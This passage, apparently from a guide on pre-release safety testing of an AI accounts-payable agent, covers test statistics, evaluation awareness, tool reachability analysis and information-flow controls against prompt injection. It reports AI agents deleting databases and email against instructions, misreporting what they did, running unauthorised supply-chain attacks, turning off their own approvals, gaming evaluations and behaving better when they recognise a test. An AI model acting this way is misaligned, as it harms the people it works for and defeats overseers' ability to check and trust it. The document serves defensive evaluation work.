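Each kind of failure needs its own limit, because in a single combined score, fewer needless questions could offset a payment to a stranger. A small company can't do as many runs as the last row requires, so testing alone can't justify letting the assistant choose the account without approval.

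Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe agent divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before the test, that the agent is unsafe. Releasing it is the better choice if the odds after the test are at most $1/L$, so the clean runs must multiply the original odds by no more than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

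If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start out even, $\tau$ is 0.01. The developer then needs 915 clean runs if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%, or 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The formula shows how severity affects the number of runs needed, but the developer still has to decide how bad each outcome is and what the starting odds are, and people at the same company may disagree about both.

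The developer should write down these choices before the first run, because it's easy to move a threshold after seeing the results. For a limit of 1%, a tester can require no failures in 299 runs, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Used alone, each rule passes an agent with a true failure rate of 1% about 5% of the time. But a tester who plans 299 runs, then extends to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second, will pass that agent about 9% of the time. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while the agent can still meet the target. That saves effort, but the tester has to plan the extensions in advance and apply a stricter rule at each stage.

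People may be tempted to extend the test, or to dismiss a bad payment because the scenario was unrealistic or the supplier would have returned the money. Kaur recommends recording the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should detect, how test cases will be chosen and the decision rule. The company should also decide who may exclude a faulty scenario, and have that person judge it without knowing whether the assistant passed.

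If the developer changes the system prompt after a failure, the count of clean runs restarts at zero. The new runs should also use new requests. For example, if the assistant guessed which Hollis supplier to pay and the developer added a sentence about suppliers with similar names, a clean rerun of the same scenario would show that the sentence works for Hollis, but not whether it works for other similar names.

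## Whether test behaviour carries over to real use

Requests with new supplier names make a count of clean runs more informative, but every run still takes place in the tester's sandbox. The assistant may act differently in the company's own mailbox if the model can tell a test from real work, if someone changes the configuration after the test, or if several agents share one ledger.

### Recognising a test

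*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without mentioning it, and a model that does mention being tested may still behave as it otherwise would.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways, on real ChatGPT conversations and on six kinds of conventional test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished trajectory and judged whether it came from a test or real use. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will oversee or check the work.

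| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector calls the trajectory a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

When GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

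The top row shows how easy the tests are to identify, but not that GPT-5.2 identified them while it worked. The detector was given the whole trajectory and asked whether it was a test, and nobody asks a model that in the middle of a task. It relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

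A tester can remove signs like these, but an agent with tools can look for others. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and took some precautions to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still found the organisation's name, inferred one operator's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. In the accounts assistant's sandbox, the signs might be 300 messages all received on one afternoon, or suppliers whose addresses end in "example.com".

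How much this matters depends on what the model does with the knowledge. Let $p_t$ be the chance of a wrong payment when the model takes the situation for a test, $p_r$ the chance when it takes it for real work, and $a$ the share of runs it takes for tests. The overall failure rate is

$$p = a\,p_t + (1-a)\,p_r.$$

Suppose $p_t$ is 0.1% and $p_r$ is 2%. If the model classifies 99% of the sandbox runs as tests, the tester measures a failure rate of about 0.12%. If it classifies only 5.4% of real requests as tests, the failure rate in real use is about 1.9%, roughly 16 times as high. But if $p_t$ and $p_r$ are equal, the two rates are the same, however good the model is at spotting tests.

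### Acting on the recognition

A tester can't find the difference between $p_t$ and $p_r$ just by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because an artificial scenario may both prompt more comments about testing and be easier to handle safely.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI addressed this problem by changing models' reasoning in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained two OpenAI models to consider a set of rules against covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, before acting. In o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers then altered the models' reasoning and found that covert actions became less common when the models were aware of being tested and more common when they weren't.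 They therefore couldn't rule out that the models' recognition of the tests caused part of the improvement. This is good evidence that $p_t$ was lower than $p_r$ for those models and actions, but a developer can't use it to work out how large the difference is for a newer model that pays invoices.

Williams and colleagues provide weaker evidence of the same kind. They had a monitor model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate how much thoughts about testing had affected its decisions. The monitor found an effect more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This evidence is weaker because it relies on one model's ratings of what influenced another.

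Counts of what models write about tests are hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo concluded that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in deployment. Forkast reports that Apollo later found awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 and in 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that it wrote about them less often.

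The second possibility, that the model recognises the test, has become more important. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He thinks it's safe to assume that later Astra models will always know they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't show that they always will, but the assumption is sensible for anyone planning a test.

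A model can also behave worse because it believes it's in a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real failure rates are higher.

The developer can measure how recognising a test affects the accounts assistant by comparing two versions of the Brandt Paper scenario. One uses a mailbox copied from the pilot, with the personal data replaced. The other contains the same two invoices among obviously fake messages. If the assistant pays the wrong invoice equally often in both, recognising a test probably has little effect on this mistake. If the rates differ, the developer should trust the realistic version more and keep looking for signs in it that reveal it is a test.

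### Changes in the model and its safeguards

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, shows how much a result depends on the configuration. The agents worked on a security task in a simulation, and some attacked software outside the scope of the task. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

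The 29.2% figure shows what the company is relying on the classifiers to stop. It isn't an estimate of how often Astra would complete such an attack for customers, who normally use it with the classifiers on. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results and says only that the behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

The simulated user also affected the outcome. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have said no, which could have stopped some of these attacks. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. AISI also tightened the instructions by listing the only parts of the local environment that the agent was allowed to act on. Astra still occasionally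 completed an attack, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the attacks.

The same problem could spoil the Hollis scenario. Suppose the simulated receptionist answers every question with "use your judgement". An assistant that correctly asks which supplier she means may then pick one, and the judge will count a wrong payment. A real receptionist would have answered "Hollis Print". The tester should write an answer for each question the assistant is likely to ask, and report separately what the assistant does when nobody gives a useful answer.

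AISI's test also ranked Astra and Sol differently from OpenAI's. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, severe misbehaviour was about half as common with Astra as with Sol, and OpenAI says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's scenario, Astra completed an unauthorised attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI sampled its employees' ordinary work, while AISI studied one kind of cyber task and drew on information from earlier incidents. The security company Socket notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the coding results support the claim that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but not that it will respect its scope everywhere.

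Socket also describes some of the flagged runs. In one, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it enabled every available action, turned off approval for each one, and then scheduled an automated task. That run is relevant to a developer whose agent can change its own approval settings, even if Sol had more flags overall.

Switching to another company's model can change the results even more. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios in which an agent could get a high score without doing the assigned task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A newer model from the same company isn't necessarily safer, as OpenAI found when it moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

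Smaller changes are easier to overlook. In an Apollo test of whether a model falsifies a log, GPT-5's rate of deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when the prompt stated the model's goal more strongly. A manager who adds "make sure every supplier is paid by Friday" to the system prompt may have a similar effect on the accounts assistant. Limits on run length matter too. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes which tasks it can solve. If the tester stops each run after 20 tool calls and the live harness allows 200, the test can't show what the assistant does after its twentieth call, when it may try unusual ways round an obstacle.

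### Several agents at once

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work separately had joined in an attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes from this that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

Agents can also cause harm together without communicating. Suppose two members of staff each ask for Brandt Paper's latest invoice to be paid, and the harness starts a copy of the assistant for each request. Both copies read the ledger, find invoice 327 open and pay it. Each copy checked the ledger immediately before paying, as the system prompt required, so a judge that reads either trajectory alone will label it safe. Rerunning the single-agent scenario would never reveal this failure, so the tester has to start two runs on one ledger at the same moment and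 check the bank's list of transfers afterwards.

### Failures in ordinary work

Users have reported failures outside any test. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his application's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

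A pre-release test could have covered this situation by connecting the agent to a copy of a live database, telling it early in a long session to change nothing, and then giving it a confusing error. Whether a few hundred runs would have included a deletion depends on how often the agent deleted data in such situations, and nobody has published that rate. The false statement about recovery would have been harder to find, because the agent could make it only in a run where it had already deleted something. To test for it directly, a tester could start some runs just after a deletion and ask the agent what can be restored.

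In another case, the user had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked well. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described in February 2026 how OpenClaw then started deleting email from her real inbox, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. The real inbox was much larger, and she thinks the software lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation to make room. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

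A practice inbox of realistic size would probably have exposed the problem. The accounts assistant's test mailbox is also too small, since it holds a few hundred messages and the real one may hold tens of thousands. Yue's trouble stopping the agent suggests another test, the *stand-down drill* that Homeland Security News Wire recommends. In this drill, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything.

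GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files on the wrong virtual machines. Now that this has happened, testers can easily test for this failure by naming three machines, hiding them, and leaving three others in view. AISI says that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing models, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions that OpenAI found more than 50 cases of its agents posting images ChatGPT users had provided to photo-sharing websites. The article doesn't say whether the agents were working for those users or were in training. Either way, a tester could check for this behaviour by planting a recognisable image among the user's files and searching the log for any attempt to send it out. A sandbox with a closed network would block the upload but still record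 the attempt.

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well. They also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. People notice an empty database within minutes, but a duplicate payment to a genuine supplier may go unnoticed until an accountant reconciles the books. A developer can therefore infer very little from a lack of reports about how often agents pay bills twice.

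### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

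Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. If OpenAI had measured only completed work, the new model might have looked like a clear improvement. Tests of the accounts assistant also need to measure both completed work and staying within scope, because a version that asks fewer needless questions may make more unapproved payments.

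OpenAI didn't release the model, so nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in public use. Withholding it was still defensible. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, as the experiment by Apollo and OpenAI suggests, then misconduct in a test is stronger evidence about real use than good behaviour is. A bad result can still be misleading if the scenario is unrealistic or if the model breaks rules because it believes that nothing is real. But users would have met GPT-6.1's faults in everyday work, and delaying a release does less damage than giving millions of people an agent that misreports its actions.

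OpenAI kept the underlying model. Jain said the company would look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to encourage the correct behaviour. If the training scenarios resemble the tests, the next model may improve more on the tests than in real use, so OpenAI needs to test it on some scenarios it has not trained on.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had therefore not fully solved dishonest reporting,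 although this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model.

The Osei Catering scenario matters more for a company that plans to run its accounts assistant on GPT-6.2 Astra. Besides looking for a second payment, the tester should check whether the assistant tells the office manager about the time-out error.

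## Working out what the tools make possible

If the assistant reports the time-out honestly in a test, the developer knows what it did in that run. Reachability analysis requires no runs and covers the actions the assistant could take, however unlikely.

### The paths through the accounts assistant

The developer first labels each tool with what it reads, who could have written that material, and what it changes or sends. In this example, the harness still accepts any payment up to £5,000 and lets the assistant write to any address.

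| Tool | Reads | Who could have written it | Changes or sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Private mail | Anyone | Nothing |
| `read_mail` | Private mail | Anyone | Nothing |
| `read_ledger` | Bank accounts and invoices | Staff | Nothing |
| `send_mail` | Nothing | – | Text to any address |
| `pay_invoice` | Nothing | – | Money to any account |

The next step is to join the labels into paths. Because every tool result goes into the conversation, a cautious analysis assumes that anything the assistant reads can influence anything it does afterwards. Two of the resulting paths are dangerous:

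- **Outside mail to payment** (`read_mail`, then `pay_invoice`): someone outside the company can influence who gets paid.
- **Ledger to outgoing mail** (`read_ledger`, then `send_mail`): suppliers' bank details can leave the company.

The developer wants the path from the ledger to payment. Incoming mail can also flow into outgoing mail. The assistant needs this path to write replies, but it could expose one supplier's message to another.

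The original duplicate payment followed the path from mail to payment when the assistant copied account 1180 from the September message. This analysis would have flagged that path before anyone thought of the Brandt Paper scenario, although it couldn't have predicted that particular mistake.

The developer can then check what each possible restriction would do.

| Change | Outside mail to payment | Ledger to outgoing mail |
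|---|---|---|
| Remove `send_mail` | Open | Closed |
| Remove `read_ledger` | Open | Closed |
| Require a person to approve each payment | Open only if that person agrees | Open |
| Have the harness take the account from the ledger | Mail can influence which invoice the assistant pays, but not the account | Open |
| Let `send_mail` write only to staff | Open | Closed to outsiders |

Counting closed paths is a poor measure of safety. Removing `read_ledger`, for example, closes one path, but the assistant would then have to take account numbers from messages.

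A new tool can also reopen a path that an earlier restriction closed. Suppose the harness restricts `pay_invoice` by taking every account from the ledger, and the company then adds `add_supplier`. If that tool can also record a new supplier's first invoice, a thief's email could lead the assistant to enter the thief as a supplier and pay the invoice, even though the restriction still works as designed. The developer therefore has to reanalyze the whole tool set, not only label the new tool.

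*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends this kind of design-time analysis to permissions spread across several agents. If one agent summarises mail and another makes payments from the summaries, neither agent alone has a dangerous path from mail to payments, but the two together do. The analysis can show where the company needs an approval step or fewer permissions.

### Checking what the tools really do

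The labels are accurate only if the developer knows what the tools actually do. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast as described but also sends a file of passwords to an outside server. It cites measurements in which 10% to 13% of tool descriptions didn't match the code. A mismatch isn't always malicious. If the company's payment software automatically emails suppliers a confirmation containing their bank details, removing `send_mail` won't stop the software from sending those details.

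ACaM reads an agent's source code and builds a graph of where data can go. A program traces the data, and a language model makes only the judgements that can't be made from the code's structure. The model can raise the sensitivity of a data source but never lower it. If the system can't interpret some code, it marks that code as unknown rather than safe.

The graph can reveal leaks that checking each tool separately would miss. In one example, a tool stores an access key in shared memory, another writes that memory to a log, and a third uploads the log to a debugging service.

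In 43 real agents, ACaM found 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials, which the researchers confirmed by hand. It also flagged about 1,800 paths of medium to high impact, which another AI agent checked. The researchers built working attacks for ten of the serious findings. The other paths could still be harmful, but about 42 extra warnings per agent is a lot for a developer to review, and the analysis doesn't identify which paths the agent is likely to use.

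*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compared reachability analysis with a list of forbidden strings. Takashita had written a trading application in which AI components must not place orders without permission. His old safety test searched one file for names such as `place_order`. That name appeared nowhere in the code, and the list omitted the functions that did place and sell orders.

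Takashita replaced the list of strings with a map of the dangerous functions that each entry point is allowed to reach. A program follows the calls through the code and reports any path that the map doesn't allow. Takashita tested both methods on a copy of the application in which he had planted eight holes, such as an order placed through a helper function. The reachability check caught all eight, while the list of strings caught two.

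The check did worse on unfamiliar code. In a second program, it first reported three entry points that could reach something dangerous, but there were 11. It didn't recognise two ways of writing code that don't appear in the trading application. Takashita fixed these faults, but a developer using such a tool for the first time wouldn't know what other faults remained.

He also had a commercial coding agent list its 143 tools and sort their effects into ten types, such as writing files or contacting people. For each type, he worked out whether the effect would still be possible if the agent lost every tool that had it except the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. Five types, including network access, were still possible through the shell. The other five, such as publishing something, needed credentials that the shell didn't have.

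The study's only author wrote both programs and planted the holes himself, and the agent classified its own tools in a single session, so the figures may not apply to other systems. The problem with the shell is general, however. If the accounts assistant had a shell, removing `pay_invoice` would stop payments only if no command could reach the payment software or find the bank's password.

### Two harmless tools that leak data together

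*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) shows how tools that each work as described can be unsafe in combination. In its example, one tool reads a company database and the other updates projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The system approves each tool individually, and the task permits both actions. But the system blocks a workflow that reads database records and then updates a GitHub project, because the records could end up outside the company.

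A similar rule for the accounts assistant could be:

```text
block send_mail if
    the recipient is outside the company
    and read_ledger ran earlier in the conversation
    and no exception covers the message
```

The rule needs the exception in the Osei Catering scenario, where the office manager wants the assistant to pay an invoice and tell the supplier. The assistant has to read the ledger before it pays, so the rule would otherwise block the message. The developer could allow a fixed notice that contains only the invoice number and the words "We have paid this invoice."

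Ravindran and Deochake measured the value of rules about combinations of tool calls by removing them from one version of their system. That version still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but only four of the eight combined workflows. With the rules, the system judged all 20 correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios and rules together, so the perfect score shows that the rules worked as intended but doesn't show whether they would cover an unfamiliar workflow.

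Their system was also cautious about harmless tools. When its main version had the fullest evidence, including source code, it restricted six of eight harmless tools and rejected the other two. Powerful tools often look dangerous in such an analysis because they could do harm, even if nobody designed them to.

### From possible losses to enforceable rules

After listing the paths, the developer still has to work out which ones matter. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this with hazard analysis, which works backwards from the losses people want to avoid. The paper adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation.

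Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. This disclosure happens without an attacker, and each tool works as intended.

1. List everyone the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting want prompt notice of changes.
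2. Turn those values into losses, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
3. Find the hazards, meaning the system behaviour that could lead to a loss, and the unsafe actions involved. Here, the agent puts private details in an email.
4. Write requirements for the losses that matter most, then turn them into rules that software can check at each tool call.

The calendar agent ends up with one rule on data flows and one on call order. An email must not contain details that are private from its recipient, and an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. The same method could produce these rules for the accounts assistant:

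| Loss | Unsafe action | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief receives the company's money | Paying an account taken from a message | The account must come from the ledger | Data flow |
| The company pays a bill twice | Paying an invoice that is no longer open | A ledger look-up showing the invoice as open must come directly before the payment | Call order |
| A supplier's bank details leak | Mailing an outsider after reading the ledger | Mail to outsiders may contain only the fixed notice | Data flow |
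| A supplier goes unpaid without anyone knowing | Hiding a failed payment | After an error, the harness must notify the person who asked | Call order |

The rule against duplicate payments would not stop two copies of the assistant from paying the same invoice at the same time, so the payment software also needs to reject the second transfer. The developer can find this problem through hazard analysis if the analysis includes other agents.

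Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four levels. Software blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and asks a person about the rest. They warn that people tire of too many approval requests, so the developer should save these requests for decisions that could cause a real loss.

Rules can also conflict. One strict policy they suggest blocks email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. If the agent had to list the events to find the scheduling conflict, it could no longer send the notices that the call-order rule requires.

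The researchers modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs. Alloy searches all possible sequences of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. After the researchers added the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules work in the model, but it doesn't show how well they work in practice, because the researchers hadn't yet built the software to enforce them in a running agent.

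A rule can also be missing. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe an agent that must read a message before replying to its sender. It could obey that rule and still leak a password between the two steps, because nobody had included password leaks in the model. They suggest forbidding every action that the rules don't explicitly allow.

A language model can draft the rules from the tool descriptions. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that rules drafted this way improved both safety and task completion on its benchmarks, but warns that they may be too strict or too loose. Someone who knows the work should therefore review them.

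### The cost of data-flow rules

Rules on data flows need labels that follow the data while the agent works. This technique is called *information-flow control*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data as trusted or untrusted, and separately by who may see it. If $\ell_i$ is the label of item $i$ in the conversation, the label of the whole conversation is

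$$\ell = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n,$$

where $\sqcup$ combines labels into one at least as restrictive as each of them. A single untrusted message makes the entire conversation untrusted. If the rule forbids payments in an untrusted conversation, the assistant can't pay anything after opening Brandt Paper's message, even if the invoice is genuine.

To avoid this, Costa and colleagues built FIDES. It stores untrusted results outside the conversation and gives the model only a name for each one. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the content. If the task requires information from the content, a separate model without tools reads it and returns an answer, which the developer can limit to yes or no or to a choice from a list. For the accounts assistant, the list could be the supplier's open invoices. A hidden instruction could then lead the separate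 model to choose the wrong open invoice, but not to supply a thief's account number.

The researchers tested both designs on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. The first two columns of figures show tasks completed without an attack, and the last shows successful injections across all four environments after the researchers removed misjudged cases.

| Agent | Banking tasks | Office tasks | Successful injections |
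|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, rules off | 98.8% | 75.0% | 152 |
| Basic, rules on | 37.5% | 37.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, rules off | 65.0% | 63.5% | 21 |
| FIDES, rules on | 52.5% | 59.0% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack in the benchmark, but they also greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent when both had to follow the rules. For a developer whose agent has no such rules, the more relevant comparison is the drop in completed banking tasks from 98.8% to 52.5%, a loss of almost half. The paper also reports that hiding data reduces task completion by only 6.3% when the rules are off, but its GPT-4o results show drops of 11.5 to 33.8 percentage points.

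GPT-4o is an old model, and FIDES completed more tasks with OpenAI's later o1, so FIDES may reduce task completion less today. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a related approach. According to Takashita, it attaches capabilities to data and checks them at each tool call. A developer considering either system should measure how many of the agent's own tasks are completed with and without it.

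Narrower rules can be less disruptive. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule that blocks outgoing email only when the conversation contains both untrusted text and sensitive data. None of the five attacks succeeded, and the agent completed all the harmless tasks. Five trials are too few to show how often the rule would interfere with ordinary work.

The restrictions can also tighten as an agent works, because each new item can make the conversation's label stricter but never relax it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this *label creep* in simulations without a language model. Spreading a task over more agents slowed the creep, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. No arrangement prevented it entirely, so developers also need a safe way to remove labels.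 The researchers counted the calls that carried a sensitive label, not the tasks that failed, so their results don't show how much work would be lost. If the accounts assistant started a new conversation for each payment, one supplier's message wouldn't block payments to the others.

### Finding permissions that a task doesn't need

A developer can also reduce the number of paths by removing permissions that the agent doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds these permissions by experiment in coding agents, which often read a project's instruction files before starting work. An attacker can add a line to such a file telling the agent to upload private data.

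1. A language model lists the permissions that the instruction file asks for.
2. The agent does a task with all of them, and a program tests the result.
3. Aletheia restores the original project, removes one permission and runs the same task with the same instructions.
4. If both results pass, and the agent really had less access in the second run, Aletheia marks the permission as unnecessary for that task and the file as suspicious.
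5. It puts the permission back and repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of the others.

With $n$ permissions, this takes $n+1$ runs. In one example, the task is to rename a function, and the file contains an instruction to upload an archive first. The agent can still rename the function without network access, so the task doesn't require that permission.

Aletheia flagged all 314 files containing attacks and three of 85 harmless ones. Every test used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same task, renaming a function. That task needs very little access, so an unrelated upload is easy to recognise. Aletheia might do worse on a task that legitimately uses the network.

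Shi and colleagues point out that a failed run doesn't prove the agent needed the missing permission, because the run may have failed for another reason. They also point out that permissions that can each be removed alone may not be removable together. For example, an agent with two editing tools can still work if it loses one of them, but not if it loses both.

The method can also mark a safeguard as unnecessary when the company needs it. Suppose the tester removes `read_ledger` from the accounts assistant, and the assistant happens to open the October message and pay invoice 327 into the right account. A judge that looks only at the outcome passes the run, so the method marks the ledger as unnecessary. But the ledger protects the company when a message contains the wrong account. The tester should include scenarios in which each safeguard is needed, and should repeat the runs.

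### What testing and analysis can each establish

Analysis is useful because it can cover actions that didn't occur in testing. Clean runs can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and an attacker will look for the rare case that fails. But if the harness takes every account from the ledger, no message can make `pay_invoice` send money to one that isn't listed there. This holds even if the model recognises a test or the developer replaces the model. With testing alone, the company would need about 180,000 clean runs to support its limit on payments to strangers.

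That conclusion is reliable only if the developer has modelled the tools correctly and the harness enforces the rules. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the set-up was supposed to have no internet access, but it was connected. An analysis based on the intended set-up would have wrongly ruled out the attacks on real companies.

An analysis of what the tools make possible doesn't show how often the assistant takes each path, so the developer needs testing to estimate losses or compare two models. The analysis also flags many paths that never cause harm, and closing them all may leave the assistant unable to do its job.

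Analysis also misses wrong choices among permitted actions. In the Hollis scenario, paying either supplier satisfies every rule in the table of losses, but the receptionist wants only one paid. Costa and colleagues note that models can misread a user's intentions even when all the data is trusted.

| Question | Testing | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant pay a stranger? | Yes, if it does so in a run; otherwise the question stays open | Yes or no, if the model of the tools is right and the harness enforces the rules |
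| How often does it make a mistake? | Gives an estimate for the situations tested | Gives no estimate |
| Does it choose the right Hollis? | Shows what it chooses | Shows only that it may pay either |
| What causes false alarms? | Unrealistic scenarios and faulty judges | Paths that the assistant never uses |
| What causes missed dangers? | Rare failures and untested situations | Effects that nobody included |

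### Analyse, restrict, then test

The two methods work best when analysis comes first, because it can remove some dangers before the tester runs any tests for them. For the accounts assistant, the developer could proceed as follows.

1. Label the five tools from their code, including any mail that the payment software sends by itself, and draw the paths.
2. Have `pay_invoice` take only an invoice number and fetch the account from the ledger. Make the payment software reject a second payment of the same invoice unless a person approves it. Limit mail to outsiders to the fixed notice.
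3. Check the restrictions without the model. A script can send forbidden calls straight to the harness, such as a message containing a bank account, and confirm that it refuses them.
4. Run the assistant with the restrictions in place, and measure the mistakes that are still possible as well as the work it completes.

The remaining tests can focus on choices such as the Hollis case, honest reports after a time-out, and injected instructions that make the assistant pay the wrong open invoice.

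Test results can also show which payments a person should approve. The company makes 6,000 payments a year, or about 24 each working day, and someone who has to approve all of them may soon stop reading the details. If most mistakes involve suppliers with similar names, the harness could ask for approval only for those payments and for payments to accounts that staff have recently changed. Changed accounts need checking because a thief may persuade an employee to enter a new account in the ledger, and the assistant will then treat that account as trusted.

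The logs can also reveal mistakes in the analysis. If a test supplier receives a payment confirmation and the log contains no `send_mail` call, the payment software has its own way of sending mail. The developer then needs to add that path to the analysis and check whether it can carry anything from the ledger.
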